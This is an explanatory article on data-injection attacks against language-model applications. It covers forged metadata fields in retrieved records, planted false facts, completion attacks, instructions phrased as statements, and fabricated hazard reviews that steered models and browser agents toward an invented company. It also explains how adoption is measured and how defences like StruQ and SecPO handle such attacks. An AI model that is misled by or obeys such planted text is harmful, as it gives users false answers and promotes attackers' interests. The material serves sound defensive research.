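# False facts and fabricated metadata in the context of language models: what models resist and what they accept

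## How a prompt is put together, who can change it, and how resistance is measured

A large language model answers by continuing a text, drawing only on that text and what it learned in training. The software around it therefore usually combines the user's question with instructions from the developer, documents found by a search, output from other programs, and labels giving each piece's origin and date. All of this together is the model's context. Someone who can add words to the context can change the answer without altering the model itself.

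One way to mislead a language model is to state something false. A wrong figure in a product sheet, a wrong date or a borrowed author's name contains no instruction and looks like ordinary data. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, observe that research on the security of AI agents (models that act through tools) has mostly focused on a different problem, in which the model mistakes text for an instruction. Separate experiments measure how often models accept plain falsehoods and which ones they resist. To understand the results, readers need some idea of how an application builds a prompt and how researchers count a success.

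### From records to one string of text

The usual way to supply documents is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four steps: formulating a query, retrieving documents, constructing the context, and generating the answer. Before any question arrives, the application cuts its documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages on similar subjects get similar embeddings. When a question comes in, the application embeds it too, fetches the passages with the closest embeddings, and pastes them into the prompt. RAG is attractive because a company can update the system's information by changing a document instead of retraining the model. The knowledge a model can use without any document is called parametric knowledge, after the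 parameters, or weights, that training adjusts.

Take an invented company assistant. The firm makes industrial pumps, and its staff ask about products, suppliers' materials and internal rules. Every record that the assistant retrieves has five fields: source, date, author, status and body. For a question about ethanol, the finished prompt might look like this:

```
Answer questions from staff. Use the records below.

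<record>
source: supplier portal
date: 2026-03-02
author: Technical Services
status: unreviewed
body: Ethanol, 99.8%. Boiling point at normal pressure: 78 °C.
</record>

At what temperature does ethanol boil?
```

The text between the two record tags is a structured section, meaning a marked-off part of the prompt with a set role. Real applications use a similar layout. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends putting a tag around each document, with subtags for the source and other metadata, and placing long documents above the question. LlamaIndex is a widely used framework for building such applications. By default, according to its guide *Defining and Customizing Documents*, it writes each item of metadata on its own line as a name, a colon and a value, with the document's text underneath. It also includes the metadata in the text from which it computes the embedding, unless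 the developer excludes a field. A false value in the author field can therefore affect which records the application retrieves, as well as how the model interprets them.

Chat software shows messages in separate bubbles, but Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* explains that the software joins them all into a single prompt before the model gets them. A program called a tokenizer then cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". A few special tokens with reserved numbers mark where each message begins and ends and whose it is. In OpenAI's own format, token 200006 opens a message and token 200007 closes it. If an outsider types the same characters into a document, the tokenizer normally turns them into ordinary tokens with other numbers.

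That protection does not extend to the text inside a message. Special tokens mark only the turns of a conversation, and everything inside a turn is ordinary text, as Penman (2026) points out in *Semantic Overlays*. Yeung (2026) notes in *Inside the Prompt* that a tokenizer treats tags like the record tags above as it would any other string. So the word "reviewed" after "status:" consists of the same tokens whether the company's software or a supplier put it there. Labels do help a model keep pieces of honest material separate, which is why Anthropic recommends them, but anyone can type them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) also found, in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, that models infer who is speaking more from how a passage sounds than from the role its tag assigns.

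### Who writes which field

The assistant's five fields look alike in the prompt, but their values have different origins.

| Field | Where the value comes from | Can a supplier choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| source | the application, from the channel through which the file arrived | no |
| date | the properties stored inside the file | yes |
| author | the properties stored inside the file | yes |
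| status | the company's review system | no |
| body | the text of the document | yes |

For email, the division is fairly clear. In Choi and colleagues' example, the mail service generates the sender's address and the message's identifier, while the writer controls the subject and the body. The division is less clear for collections of documents. A Word file carries properties, which Microsoft describes as details that identify the file, such as its title, author name and subject. Microsoft's *Content metadata properties used in Azure AI Search* lists the author, creation date and last-modified date among the values that the search service's indexer extracts from a Word file, and the person who made the file can set these to anything.

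The application prints the author line in its own format, next to the status line. The status value came from the review system and the author value from a stranger's laptop, but the prompt doesn't show this difference. A developer may therefore assume that all four metadata fields are the company's own, when two of them are not.

### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can write

Security researchers usually sort attackers into three types by how much they know about the system, as the US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries and read the responses. Gray-box attackers cover the range in between. For example, one might know the architecture but not the weights, while another might know the weights but not the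 training data.

An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their ability to write to it. An attacker who has a copy of the weights but cannot add a sentence to the pump maker's records is no threat to the assistant's answers, whereas a supplier who knows nothing about the model but uploads product sheets every month might be. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, accounts for this by specifying the attacker's access to each component separately. For the document collection, it treats as realistic an attacker who can insert new documents but cannot read or delete existing ones, which matches the supplier's position.

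The term "gray-box" means different things in different papers, because authors define it to suit their attack. In *Invisible Hands* (2025), which concerns flipping bits in the memory that stores a model's weights, a gray-box attacker knows only the model's architecture. In *SoK* (2025), the attacker sees limited signals such as log probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. In *CPA-RAG* (2025), the attacker has picked up hints about the model's family or the behaviour of the search by using the system. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), the attacker knows how the developer fine-tuned the model, including the instruction template, and has a sample of similar data. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes access to logs and documentation in its definition.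 *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) warns that some research described as black-box is actually gray-box.

From here on, a gray-box attacker is someone who knows how the prompt is laid out and can write into part of it, but cannot see or change the model's weights or the application's instructions. Choi and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who knows the data format. Framework developers publish their default templates and model companies publish their recommended layouts, so a supplier could make a decent guess at the assistant's format from public manuals alone.

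Such a supplier can put a false statement in the body of the product sheet, for example that ethanol boils at 92 °C. The supplier can instead put a false value in a metadata field, for instance by giving an outdated sheet this year's date or listing the pump maker's own engineering department as the author. A related method is the forged field, which is text in the body that the model mistakes for one of the application's own labels. The remaining option is an injected instruction, a sentence in the body that is addressed to the model instead of the reader and meant to make it carry out a task for the attacker.

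### Counting what the model accepts

The natural measure for false statements and false metadata is the adoption rate, the share of cases in which the model gives the planted false value as its answer. For orders, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, but that goal varies between studies. Penman ran several benchmarks. In one, an attack succeeds when the response begins with a planted string, in another when it contains something like a phishing link, and in a third when the model grants access to someone without the password. Attack success rates from different benchmarks should not be ranked together unless someone has checked that they measure the same thing.

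An adoption rate also means little unless the tester, before planting false facts, asks each question with no documents in the prompt and keeps only those the model answers correctly. If the model doesn't know the boiling point of ethanol, a record that gives it as 92 °C contradicts nothing the model knows, and the system is working as designed when it answers 92. The same is true of the pump maker's own warranty terms, which presumably weren't in any model's training data.

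Screening of this kind can change a result substantially. Penman tested planted orders to answer a trivia question, and counted a model as obeying if its response contained the correct answer. Without screening, a model that obeyed but got the trivia wrong would have counted as resisting. When Penman kept only the 231 of 494 questions that the model could answer when asked alone, the measured rate of obedience rose from 40% to 68%. Each model needs its own screening, since a second model could answer 263 questions and a quarter of the two sets did not overlap.

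The tester then uses a clean prompt with the same question, fields and length as the planted one, changing only the false value, so that it has 78 where the planted prompt has 92. The clean prompt still includes a record because adding any record might change the answer, and the tester wants to measure the effect of the falsehood alone. In one of Penman's tests, a language model that had a description of a defence tried 222 times to get past it. An attempt counted only if the telltale output appeared when the passage contained the attack and did not appear when a passage on the same topic contained no attack.

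If the prompt holds several records, the tester should also run each case with the records swapped. Palanisamy and colleagues list ordering and truncation among the details of context construction that can affect whether an answer stays factual. If the sheet that gives 92 °C always comes last, right above the question, a high adoption rate might be due to its position, and the tester can measure that effect only by comparing the results with those of the swapped run.

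The last step is to score the answer. The assistant may adopt the false value and answer 92, reject it and answer 78 without comment, flag it by pointing out that the sheet contradicts the accepted figure, or abstain and give no figure. The adoption rate treats the last three outcomes as the same, although the differences would matter to an engineer about to heat a tank of ethanol. A model can therefore get a perfect adoption rate of zero by abstaining on every question.

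The benchmark SEP ("Should it be Executed or Processed?") checks whether a model ignores a harmless question planted in a document but answers it when the user's instruction asks it. Penman trained one model with the method of SecAlign, a published defence. The model scored 95% for keeping the two situations apart, but it answered only 15% of the questions when the user asked them.

Scoring also needs a rule for answers that repeat the false value for a good reason, such as to correct it. On one benchmark, the scorer recorded only one successful attack against Penman's defence across two sets of questions. The response had quoted the planted sentence while reasoning about it, then answered properly without the phishing link, but the scorer counted the link in the quotation. A scorer that only searches for the false value would make the same mistake with "the sheet gives 92 °C, which is wrong".

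### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, the assistant's model can correctly answer 150 questions. It gives the false value 3 times (2%) with clean records and 60 times (40%) with planted records. The lift is the difference between the two rates, 38 percentage points. The 3 cases in the clean run might be slips, ambiguous questions or scoring errors, and subtracting the clean rate removes cases that the planting didn't cause.

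Since the same 150 questions appear in both runs, each question forms a pair, and the pairs fall into four groups:

| | Planted run: false value | Planted run: other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run: false value | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Clean run: other answer | 58 | 89 | 147 |
| Total | 60 | 90 | 150 |

In 58 pairs the answer changed towards the false value, and in 1 pair it changed away from it. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only these two numbers. The other 91 pairs came out the same way in both runs, so they carry no information about the direction of change. If planting had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the 59 changes ought to split roughly down the middle, like tosses of a fair coin. With $b$ for the changes towards the false value and $c$ for the changes away from it, the test statistic is

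$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(58-1)^2}{58+1} = \frac{3249}{59} \approx 55.1$$

If there were no real effect, this statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty. An exact coin-toss calculation also works, and is the one to use when there are fewer than about 25 changes. The chance that 59 fair tosses split 58 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction, is about $2 \times 10^{-16}$.

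Now suppose that an erratic model, which often changes its answers for no particular reason, changed 58 answers towards the false value and 40 away from it. The lift would still be 12 points, but the statistic would be $18^2/98 \approx 3.3$, short of the usual threshold. Reporting only the 58 switches to the false value would not distinguish this model from the earlier one.

The test checks whether there is an effect, and the lift measures its size. With enough questions, a lift of one point would pass the test but be of no practical interest. It might not be reproducible in a new run, because Penman puts the noise between runs on SEP at about two points when the model always chooses its most likely next token. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, so ten rewordings of the ethanol question do not count as ten pairs. It treats the 90 other answers in the planted run the same,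 whether they are correct boiling points or refusals.

### Why a run with no attack is needed

In the invented example, the clean run produced 3 false values out of 150, few enough to ignore. In an appendix to *Semantic Overlays*, Penman describes faults that clean runs exposed in the scoring and test items of two real benchmarks. Each clean run presented an item without an injection to check whether the scorer still reported a success, which requires one extra answer per item.

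SEP's planted questions have short answers, and the published scorer counts a hit if the answer's letters appear anywhere in the response. It therefore found "pen" in "open mic night" and "cat" in "indicates". Of 18 items in which a defended model appeared to have answered the planted question, 3 were scored the same way when the prompt contained no planted question. Matching only whole words would reject "bananas" when the answer is "banana", and across all of Penman's data it would have removed 79 genuine hits along with 65 false ones. Penman settled on a rule that requires a whole word but allows common endings.

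The correction lowered the rate at which the undefended model answered planted questions only slightly, from 72.6% to 71.7%. It lowered the defended model's rate from 2.9% to 1.2%, so more than half of the original figure was scoring error. The same small number of false hits barely changes the total when most attacks work but makes up most of it when most attacks fail, and claims that a model has become resistant rest on those low totals.

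The corrected rule is also imperfect. Penman had a language model review 314 of the hits that remained for an earlier version of the defence, and it attributed 67 of them to ordinary vocabulary, such as the "heart" of a contract. Penman reports these 67 hits but does not subtract them, because the planted question may have influenced some of those answers.

The other benchmark, TensorTrust, consists of prompts that guard an access code and attacks that people wrote to get past them. One existing program for running it had no slot for instructions that come after the attacker's text, so it dropped more than three quarters of the items. Of the 165 it kept, 52 never state the code. The benchmark also checks that the model still lets in someone with the right code. On the 52 items without the code, a model can pass this check only by guessing, and it passed 58% of the time, compared with 89%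 where the prompt gave the code.

Other faults lie in the benchmark itself. One prompt requires Einstein's mass–energy equation followed by the name of the most famous Inca leader, but the code recorded in the benchmark omits the name. A model that correctly refuses the incomplete code is marked as failing.

Searching the prompts for the code does not filter out such items. Penman compared that search with a trial in which the undefended model received the correct code and no attack, and the two methods gave different results for 187 of the 776 items. The model refused the correct code in 116 items whose prompts contained it, and granted access in 71 items whose prompts did not, usually because those prompts described a condition instead of a password. Penman relied on the trial results and scored the check for legitimate access only on the 583 items where the undefended model had accepted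 the correct code.

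## Believing a false statement and obeying an injected instruction

A supplier's product sheet can mislead the pump maker's assistant in two ways. It can give a false boiling point of 92 °C. If the assistant repeats that figure to an engineer, it is still doing the job the engineer gave it, but with a wrong number. The sheet can also tell the assistant to recommend the supplier's own solvent in every answer. If the assistant complies, it is doing a job the supplier gave it.

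A model believes a false statement when it uses that statement as a premise while doing the task its user or developer set. It obeys an injected instruction when it does a task that only the attacker set. "Believes" here refers only to a pattern in the model's answers, not to what goes on inside it.

Preventing the two failures requires different information. A model can reject the supplier's order based on its source alone, because the supplier has no authority to instruct the assistant, whatever the facts about ethanol. But the source doesn't settle whether ethanol boils at 92 °C, and repeating that figure does harm only if it is false.

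### Four kinds of attack

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they are direct or indirect and by whether they work through instructions or data. A direct attack comes from the user typing the prompt, while an indirect attack comes from someone who leaves text somewhere for the model to find.

| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Classic prompt injection: a user tells a chatbot to play a character with no rules | Indirect prompt injection: a web page includes an order to send money |
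| Data | Persuasive adversarial prompts: a user wraps a forbidden request in a sentimental family story | Attacks by content: a web page falsely promises free flights in return for a payment |

The supplier's wrong boiling point belongs in the bottom right cell. Schlichtkrull overstates the gap in research by describing that cell as previously unstudied, since the 2024 attack PoisonedRAG had already used invented facts planted in documents to change a model's answers. The cell also includes slanted accounts, bad arguments and the omission of awkward details, all of which can mislead a reader without containing a false statement.

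Agents need to be influenced by some of what they read. An agent looking for cheap flights should change its plan when it finds a lower price, and if the seller is honest, the user wants the agent to deal with them. As Schlichtkrull writes, "Persuadability is a feature, not a bug". The difficulty is working out which sources should be able to persuade the agent.

### Where the model places the attacker's text

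Choi and colleagues' notation makes the difference more exact. They write $I$ for the instructions and split the remaining context into trusted data $D_T$, which the application or its tools generate, and untrusted data $D_U$, which an outsider can control. The attacker's text is $D_A$, and $D_U \,\|\, D_A$ means that the attacker has embedded this text in the untrusted data. In the pump maker's records, the source and status values belong to $D_T$, and the date, author and body values belong to $D_U$. All five field names also belong to $D_T$ because the application writes them.

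In instruction injection, the model produces almost the same output as if the attacker's text had been part of the instructions:

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I \,\|\, D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

In what Choi and colleagues call agent data injection, the model produces almost the same output as if the text had been part of the trusted data:

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A, D_U))$$

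The left-hand sides are identical because in both cases the attacker has written only into $D_U$. The right-hand sides show where the model acts as if it had found the text. If a supplier forges a status field and the model believes it, the supplier has carried out data injection. The assistant still answers the engineer's question, but it treats an unreviewed sheet as reviewed.

Choi and colleagues have no equation for a third case, in which the supplier simply lies. The model can correctly identify "92 °C" as text the supplier wrote in the body of a sheet and still answer 92.

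| | The model treats the text as part of | Whose task it performs | Would perfect separation of the parts stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction injection | $I$ | the attacker's | yes |
| Data injection | $D_T$ | the user's, with the attacker's data | yes |
| Plain false statement | $D_U$, where it belongs | the user's, with the attacker's data | no |

A tester can't distinguish the third case from the other two by comparing outputs alone. If the developer's own instructions gave the boiling point as 92 °C, the model would presumably also answer 92, so both equations can hold even when the model correctly identifies where the false figure came from. The tester has to check separately which source the model attributes the figure to. One way is to ask the model who supplied it, although the answer may not reflect how the model actually read the text. A better way is to mark the body so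 clearly that the model can't mistake its origin, and see whether it still answers 92.

In this notation, "untrusted" describes who could have written a text, and most untrusted text is true. Choi and colleagues say that a model must not rely on untrusted text for sensitive decisions without proper validation. But the assistant's job is to answer questions using supplier sheets, so it relies on untrusted text all the time.

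### Cases near the line

Schlichtkrull's test case is a pair of advertisements for airline tickets at £100. In one, the seller tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. In the other, the seller promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. Suppose a rival charges £60. An agent that obeys the first advertisement pays £40 too much even though it has both prices. An agent that believes the second calculates a net price of £10 and buys the ticket, which is the correct decision if the seller pays the refund. The second advertisement uses the user's goal of finding the cheapest ticket rather than overriding it, and its only fault is that the promise is false.

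The grammar of an attack is a poor guide to whether it is a false statement or an injected instruction. PIAtlas, the taxonomy of prompt injection in Damianakis and Psounis's *SoK* (2026), sorts attacks by how the attacker builds the text, into 6 classes, 34 techniques and 131 finer forms. One technique, indirect phrasing, covers instructions that don't look like commands. In its examples, an email assistant is supposed to summarise an inbox, and an attacker wants it to send the meeting notes to an outside address. In the form called a declarative statement, the attacker writes that assistants handling this inbox send the notes to that address. The sentence is phrased as a fact but is meant as an instruction. A model could accept that other assistants do this and still have no reason to do it, so the attack works only if the model takes the description as a rule for itself.

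PIAtlas has a separate entry for false premises, in which the attacker states that the outside address is the user's registered backup address and asks the assistant to send the notes there. The false fact makes the request look sensible. PIAtlas files false facts about the world under social engineering, along with claims of authority and appeals to sympathy. It puts false claims about the model's own identity, mode or surroundings in a class for invented scenarios.

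PIAtlas defines every injection as giving an instruction, so a wrong boiling point with no request attached doesn't count as one. But a false statement can cause an action as well as a wrong answer if the user has already made the action depend on a fact. Suppose a purchasing clerk asks the assistant to reorder seals if the supplier's stock falls below 500, and the supplier, who has thousands, reports 200. The assistant places the order, following only the clerk's instruction. Damianakis and Psounis encounter attacks of this type, in which invented facts change the outcome of a conditional step, when they map other researchers' categories onto their own, and they acknowledge that a false premise alone can be the whole attack.

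A false note that a task is complete is harder to classify, because the same words can cause any of the three failures. For example, the supplier might write in the body of a sheet that the safety check on a solvent is finished. If the model reads this as the supplier's claim and accepts it, it has believed a false statement. If it mistakes the note for a status message from the company's own review system, the failure is data injection.

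The third possibility is that the note sets up an instruction. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) describe completion attacks in *StruQ*. The attacker adds a fake answer to the user's question, so that the model behaves as if that task were over, and then adds a new instruction. The most effective version copies the application's real separators. Chen, Piet and colleagues count the attack as instruction injection because it aims to get the model to carry out the new instruction, but it depends on a false statement about what has already happened.

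### What models learn from training against injected instructions

Model developers have responded to injected instructions by ranking sources according to their authority to give instructions. In the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues introduced and OpenAI deployed in GPT-4o mini, the developer's system message ranks above the user's message, and tool output ranks below both. Damianakis and Psounis summarise several vendors' current rules in a similar ranking, with retrieved documents, web pages and uploaded files at the bottom, where they have no authority to give instructions. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models treat an instruction inside tool text as information by default, and they are supposed to base their answers on information.

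StruQ, which predates the hierarchy by several months, uses a simple two-level form of such training. Its front end puts the developer's prompt and the outside data into separate sections marked with reserved tokens, and filters out any text in the data that could imitate those tokens. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on two kinds of example. In the ordinary ones, the only instruction was in the prompt section. In the others, the data section contained an extra instruction, which the correct response ignored. The success rate of hand-written attacks fell below 2%. Protection varied against attacks that a program refined automatically. On a Llama model, the success rate of one such method fell from 97% to 9%, but that of another fell only from 97% to 58%.

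A more recent method, which Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) present in *SecPO*, states the goal of the training mathematically. Let $x_{\text{clean}}$ be a prompt with its data, and $x_{\text{inj}}$ the same input after an attacker has added an instruction to the data. An ideal model would respond to the second exactly as an undefended model responds to the first:

$$\pi_{\text{oracle}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}}) = \pi_{\text{undef}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

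Here $\pi$ stands for the probabilities a model gives to possible responses. Nobody has the ideal model, but its responses on the training examples are available, because the trainers made each injected input from a clean one and can run the undefended model on the original. Each example comes with a good response $y_w$, which answers the user, and a bad response $y_l$, which answers the attacker. For any response $y$, let $r(y)$ be the probability that the new model $\pi_\theta$ gives it under attack, divided by the probability that the undefended model gives it on the clean input:

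$$r(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{undef}}(y \mid x_{\text{clean}})}$$

Training adjusts the new model to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference model counts. The loss falls as the good response gains probability relative to the bad one. The earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, had $x_{\text{inj}}$ in the denominator of $r(y)$ too, which tied the new model to the undefended model's behaviour under attack. SecPO also trains on stronger attacks, which a second model finds by repeated attempts. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against SecPO and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign, with no noticeable loss on nine tests of ordinary ability.

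Under this scheme, the supplier's sheet counts as a clean input because it contains a wrong boiling point but no instruction. The ideal response to a clean input is whatever the undefended model would have output, so if that is 92, the target is 92. The training is meant to keep the model using its data exactly as it did before, even when the data is false.

The equation would allow trainers to treat the false sentence as the injection and train the model to answer as if it weren't there, but the model would need some evidence about ethanol to reject only false statements, and the sentence's location provides none. Location is enough for orders, because the model can learn to follow none that appear in the data section. If it learned to believe no statements in that section, it couldn't answer questions from documents.

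The published success rates don't measure this. In StruQ an attack succeeds if the model obeys the hidden instruction, and in SecPO if it completes the attacker's task, so neither would count an answer of 92 as a failure. Choi and colleagues did test data injection against defences for agents, and it got through some that stopped nearly all instruction injection.

### A detector that misses invented facts

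Some applications screen documents with a separate detector before passing them to the main model. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes one called nokast-secureRAG, fine-tuned from a model of about half a billion parameters. It reads the user's question together with the retrieved text and labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious. Reading both gives the detector context for sentences such as an order to delete all previous output, which is normal in a disk utility's manual but alarming in a news story.

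A larger model wrote the training examples, and a still larger one from a different family checked the labels. On 659 test records from the same source, the detector caught 99.4% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless texts. Rai then tried it on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, each containing an invented answer to a question but no instructions.

| | Attacks caught, Rai's own test | Harmless texts flagged, Rai's own test | Invented facts caught, PoisonedRAG |
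|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 68.8% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Model before tuning | 11.6% | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| Model after tuning | 99.4% | 2.6% | 0.7% |

The tuned detector classified 298 of the 300 passages as safe. It flagged invented facts less often than it flagged harmless documents in its own test, although the two sets of texts differ too much for a strict comparison. Tuning did not remove a working ability to detect false statements, because the untuned model caught only about one false passage in seven. Rai did not test true passages from the same collection, so it is unclear how many of those catches were due to chance.

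According to Rai, the tuning sharpened the model's response to injected instructions but weakened its earlier, vaguer response to suspicious text. One of the four attack families in the training data was called "poisoning", but its examples, like the rest, had an adversarial payload embedded in the text. The detector looks for text that conflicts with what the user is trying to do, and an invented answer fits the user's question. Rai treats the result as a limit on the tool's scope and recommends a separate check on facts.

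### Claims against commands in the same place

If models and detectors have learned to resist orders but not falsehoods, an attacker should do better with a false claim than with a command. A fair test puts both in the same place on the same page. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on recommendations in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*. They asked two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for ranked shortlists of restaurants, hotels or tours in a named city, and saved the web pages the models retrieved. They then edited a single page to promote one business and gave the model the same pages again in the same order. Sonnet 5 wrote the edits for both models and had up to 20 attempts per trial to move the business to first place.

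A claim in this experiment presents a ranking as part of the page's content, for instance in a list or an answer to a frequently asked question. A directive is a system-style instruction about how to rank. The claims did not have to be true. Caville and colleagues scored each trial by normalised rank gain:

$$\mathrm{NRG} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\rho_0 - \rho^*}{L - 1},\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

where $L$ is the length of the list, $\rho_0$ the starting rank and $\rho^*$ the best rank in any of the attempts. A business missing from the list counts as rank $L+1$. In a list of five, a business that climbs from nowhere to third place scores $(6-3)/4 = 0.75$. One that climbs to first would score 1.25, which the formula cuts to 1. Second place also scores 1, so a perfect score doesn't always mean the business came top.

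The comparison covers three settings, and within each one the place on the page and any encoding of the text stay the same.

| Where the text stood | Claims: mean gain (trials) | Directives: mean gain (trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible page text | 0.958 (12) | 0.208 (12) |
| Link titles and image descriptions | 0.562 (8) | 0.146 (12) |
| The same, in Base64 encoding | 0.500 (4) | 0.375 (8) |

In visible text, claims moved the business to first place in 10 of 12 trials, while directives did so in 2 of 12. Claims worked better than directives on both models. On Sonnet 5, directives had almost no effect, with a mean gain of 0.042 compared with 0.917 for claims. Chance doesn't explain the successes, because the business never came first when Caville and colleagues ran the unedited pages 160 times.

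The sample is small, though, and the 12 trials in visible text are far from independent, because they test three techniques in four situations drawn from two queries and two models. The results also take the best of 20 attempts, so they show what a persistent attacker can achieve, and a single planted page would do worse. Both models come from one company, and their training against injected instructions may have limited the directives' effect. Sonnet 5 sometimes identified a directive as an embedded instruction and named the page it came from, but neither model consistently recognised claims as manipulation.

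One of the successful runs is an example of the third case from the notation. Sonnet 5 was both the attacker and the recommender in this run, through separate calls. As attacker, it put invented review figures into link titles on a tour company's own website. As recommender, it correctly attributed the claim to its source, noting that the company "markets itself as" top-rated, but still moved the company from off the list to second place. Two attempts later, it ranked the company first and stated the invented figures as fact.

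### False safety warnings

Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, cite the SIREN experiment as evidence that claims work better than instructions, but in their own test instructions worked slightly more often. They planted reviews on pages about ten kinds of travel service, such as diving centres and taxi drivers, and counted how often a model recommended a fictitious company, LocalGems. The reviews reported invented hazards at the real companies, for example that a guide had abandoned a family during a medical emergency. With no filter, the hazard reviews succeeded on 60.4% of queries and injected instructions on 66.0%.

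The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results disagree. Zendel and colleagues used fixed texts instead of refining them over 20 attempts, took their injected instructions from another group's earlier work, and included models from several companies. In each comparison, a false claim worked nearly as well as a command or better.

The order changed when Zendel and colleagues ran the planted texts through two detectors and multiplied the share that passed by the success rate without a filter.

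| | No filter | Behind ProtectAI's classifier | Behind Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard reviews | 60.4% | 60.4% | 47.1% |
| Injected instructions | 66.0% | 35.7% | 10.6% |

They also put one planted page on the web and asked four browser agents for a recommendation, 20 times for each attack. Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose LocalGems every time after reading the hazard reviews and 20% of the time after reading the injected instructions. Perplexity's Comet chose it 60% and 0% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex browser 20% and 0%. Brave's assistant chose it every time under both attacks. These products run their own prompts and filters, so the test can't show which part of them stopped the commands.

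Zendel and colleagues stress that no review addresses the model. But the sample reviews do tell other travellers to avoid one company and choose LocalGems. PIAtlas would count this as a form of indirect phrasing, in which a model acts on an instruction addressed to a human reader. So it's unclear whether the models believed the reported hazard or followed the advice.

The control runs suggest that the alleged hazard explains the attack's success. Reviews that only praised LocalGems succeeded on 6.8% of queries. Reviews that accused the real companies of unethical but not dangerous conduct succeeded on 8.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from praise alone. On pages with no planted reviews, the models chose LocalGems 0.7% of the time. In most of the successful hazard attacks, the model explicitly ruled out a real company, as a sensible person might after reading that it abandons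 customers in emergencies.

The attack works by influencing how the model reasons about evidence, so an instruction about evidence can interrupt it. Zendel and colleagues told three models to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it, or if the accounts making it closely resembled one another, and to look for independent support before rejecting a company. The attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. The models still mentioned the hazard in 98.4% of their answers, but they ruled out a real company in only 4.0%, down from 90.9%. The attackers in this test did not adapt to the instruction, for instance by spreading the story over more accounts in more varied words. Zendel and colleagues also did not measure how the rule affects true warnings. A model following it would treat a warning from the first customer to notice a danger as unverified until another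 source supported it.

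## What happens when the context contradicts what the model knows

No model could have learned about LocalGems in training, because Zendel and colleagues invented the company. Ethanol is a different case. The pump maker's assistant can give its boiling point with no records in the prompt, so a sheet that gives 92 °C creates a knowledge conflict, meaning a contradiction between the context and the model's parametric knowledge. (The term also covers two parts of the context that contradict each other.)

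Neither the context nor the model's training data is always the better source. Training data stops at some date and includes errors, while a document in the context, such as a supplier's sheet, may contain a false figure. Context-faithfulness is how closely an answer follows the context, whether or not the context is true.

Whether a model should rely on the context or on its own knowledge can also depend on the question. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) gives the example of a user who pastes in an opinion article. The model should answer from the text if the user asks for the article's main argument, but it needs outside knowledge if the user asks for criticisms of that argument, because the article may present misleading claims as established fact.

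### Why the early findings disagreed

Longpre and colleagues (2021) took real passages and replaced the correct answer with another name. For example, a model asked whom you meet at the gates of heaven answers Saint Peter from memory, but the altered passage names Mary Quant, a British fashion designer, as the keeper of the keys. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) report in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* that models kept their own answers in up to 20% of cases on one set of questions and up to 75% on another.

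In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie and colleagues had a language model write the whole false passage instead. One passage names Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and supports this with a government website and a royal palace. According to Kortukov and colleagues' summary of the result, models changed their answers more often when the false evidence looked realistic. But when several passages disagreed, models often preferred the ones that supported what they had learned in training.

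These experiments used different kinds of text. After a name swap, the rest of the passage still describes Saint Peter, so "Saint Peter" may be a sensible answer. The passage about Néma is consistent throughout. The experiments also used different models, and later researchers who tried name swaps on the GPT-3 family found that those models kept their own answers less often. Even a fluent passage does not always change a model's answer. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues, 2026) shows a Llama model that still names Apple as the developer of macOS after reading a passage that credits the BBC.

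Kortukov and colleagues changed two things at once by using real, unaltered documents and keeping only questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, so the document was the correct source.

| How the testers made the document | Which source is right | How often models kept their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped a name in a real passage | the model's training | up to 20% or 75%, depending on the questions |
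| Had a language model write a false passage | the model's training | less often when the passage looked realistic |
| Used a real document unchanged | the document | 0.1% to 6.2% |

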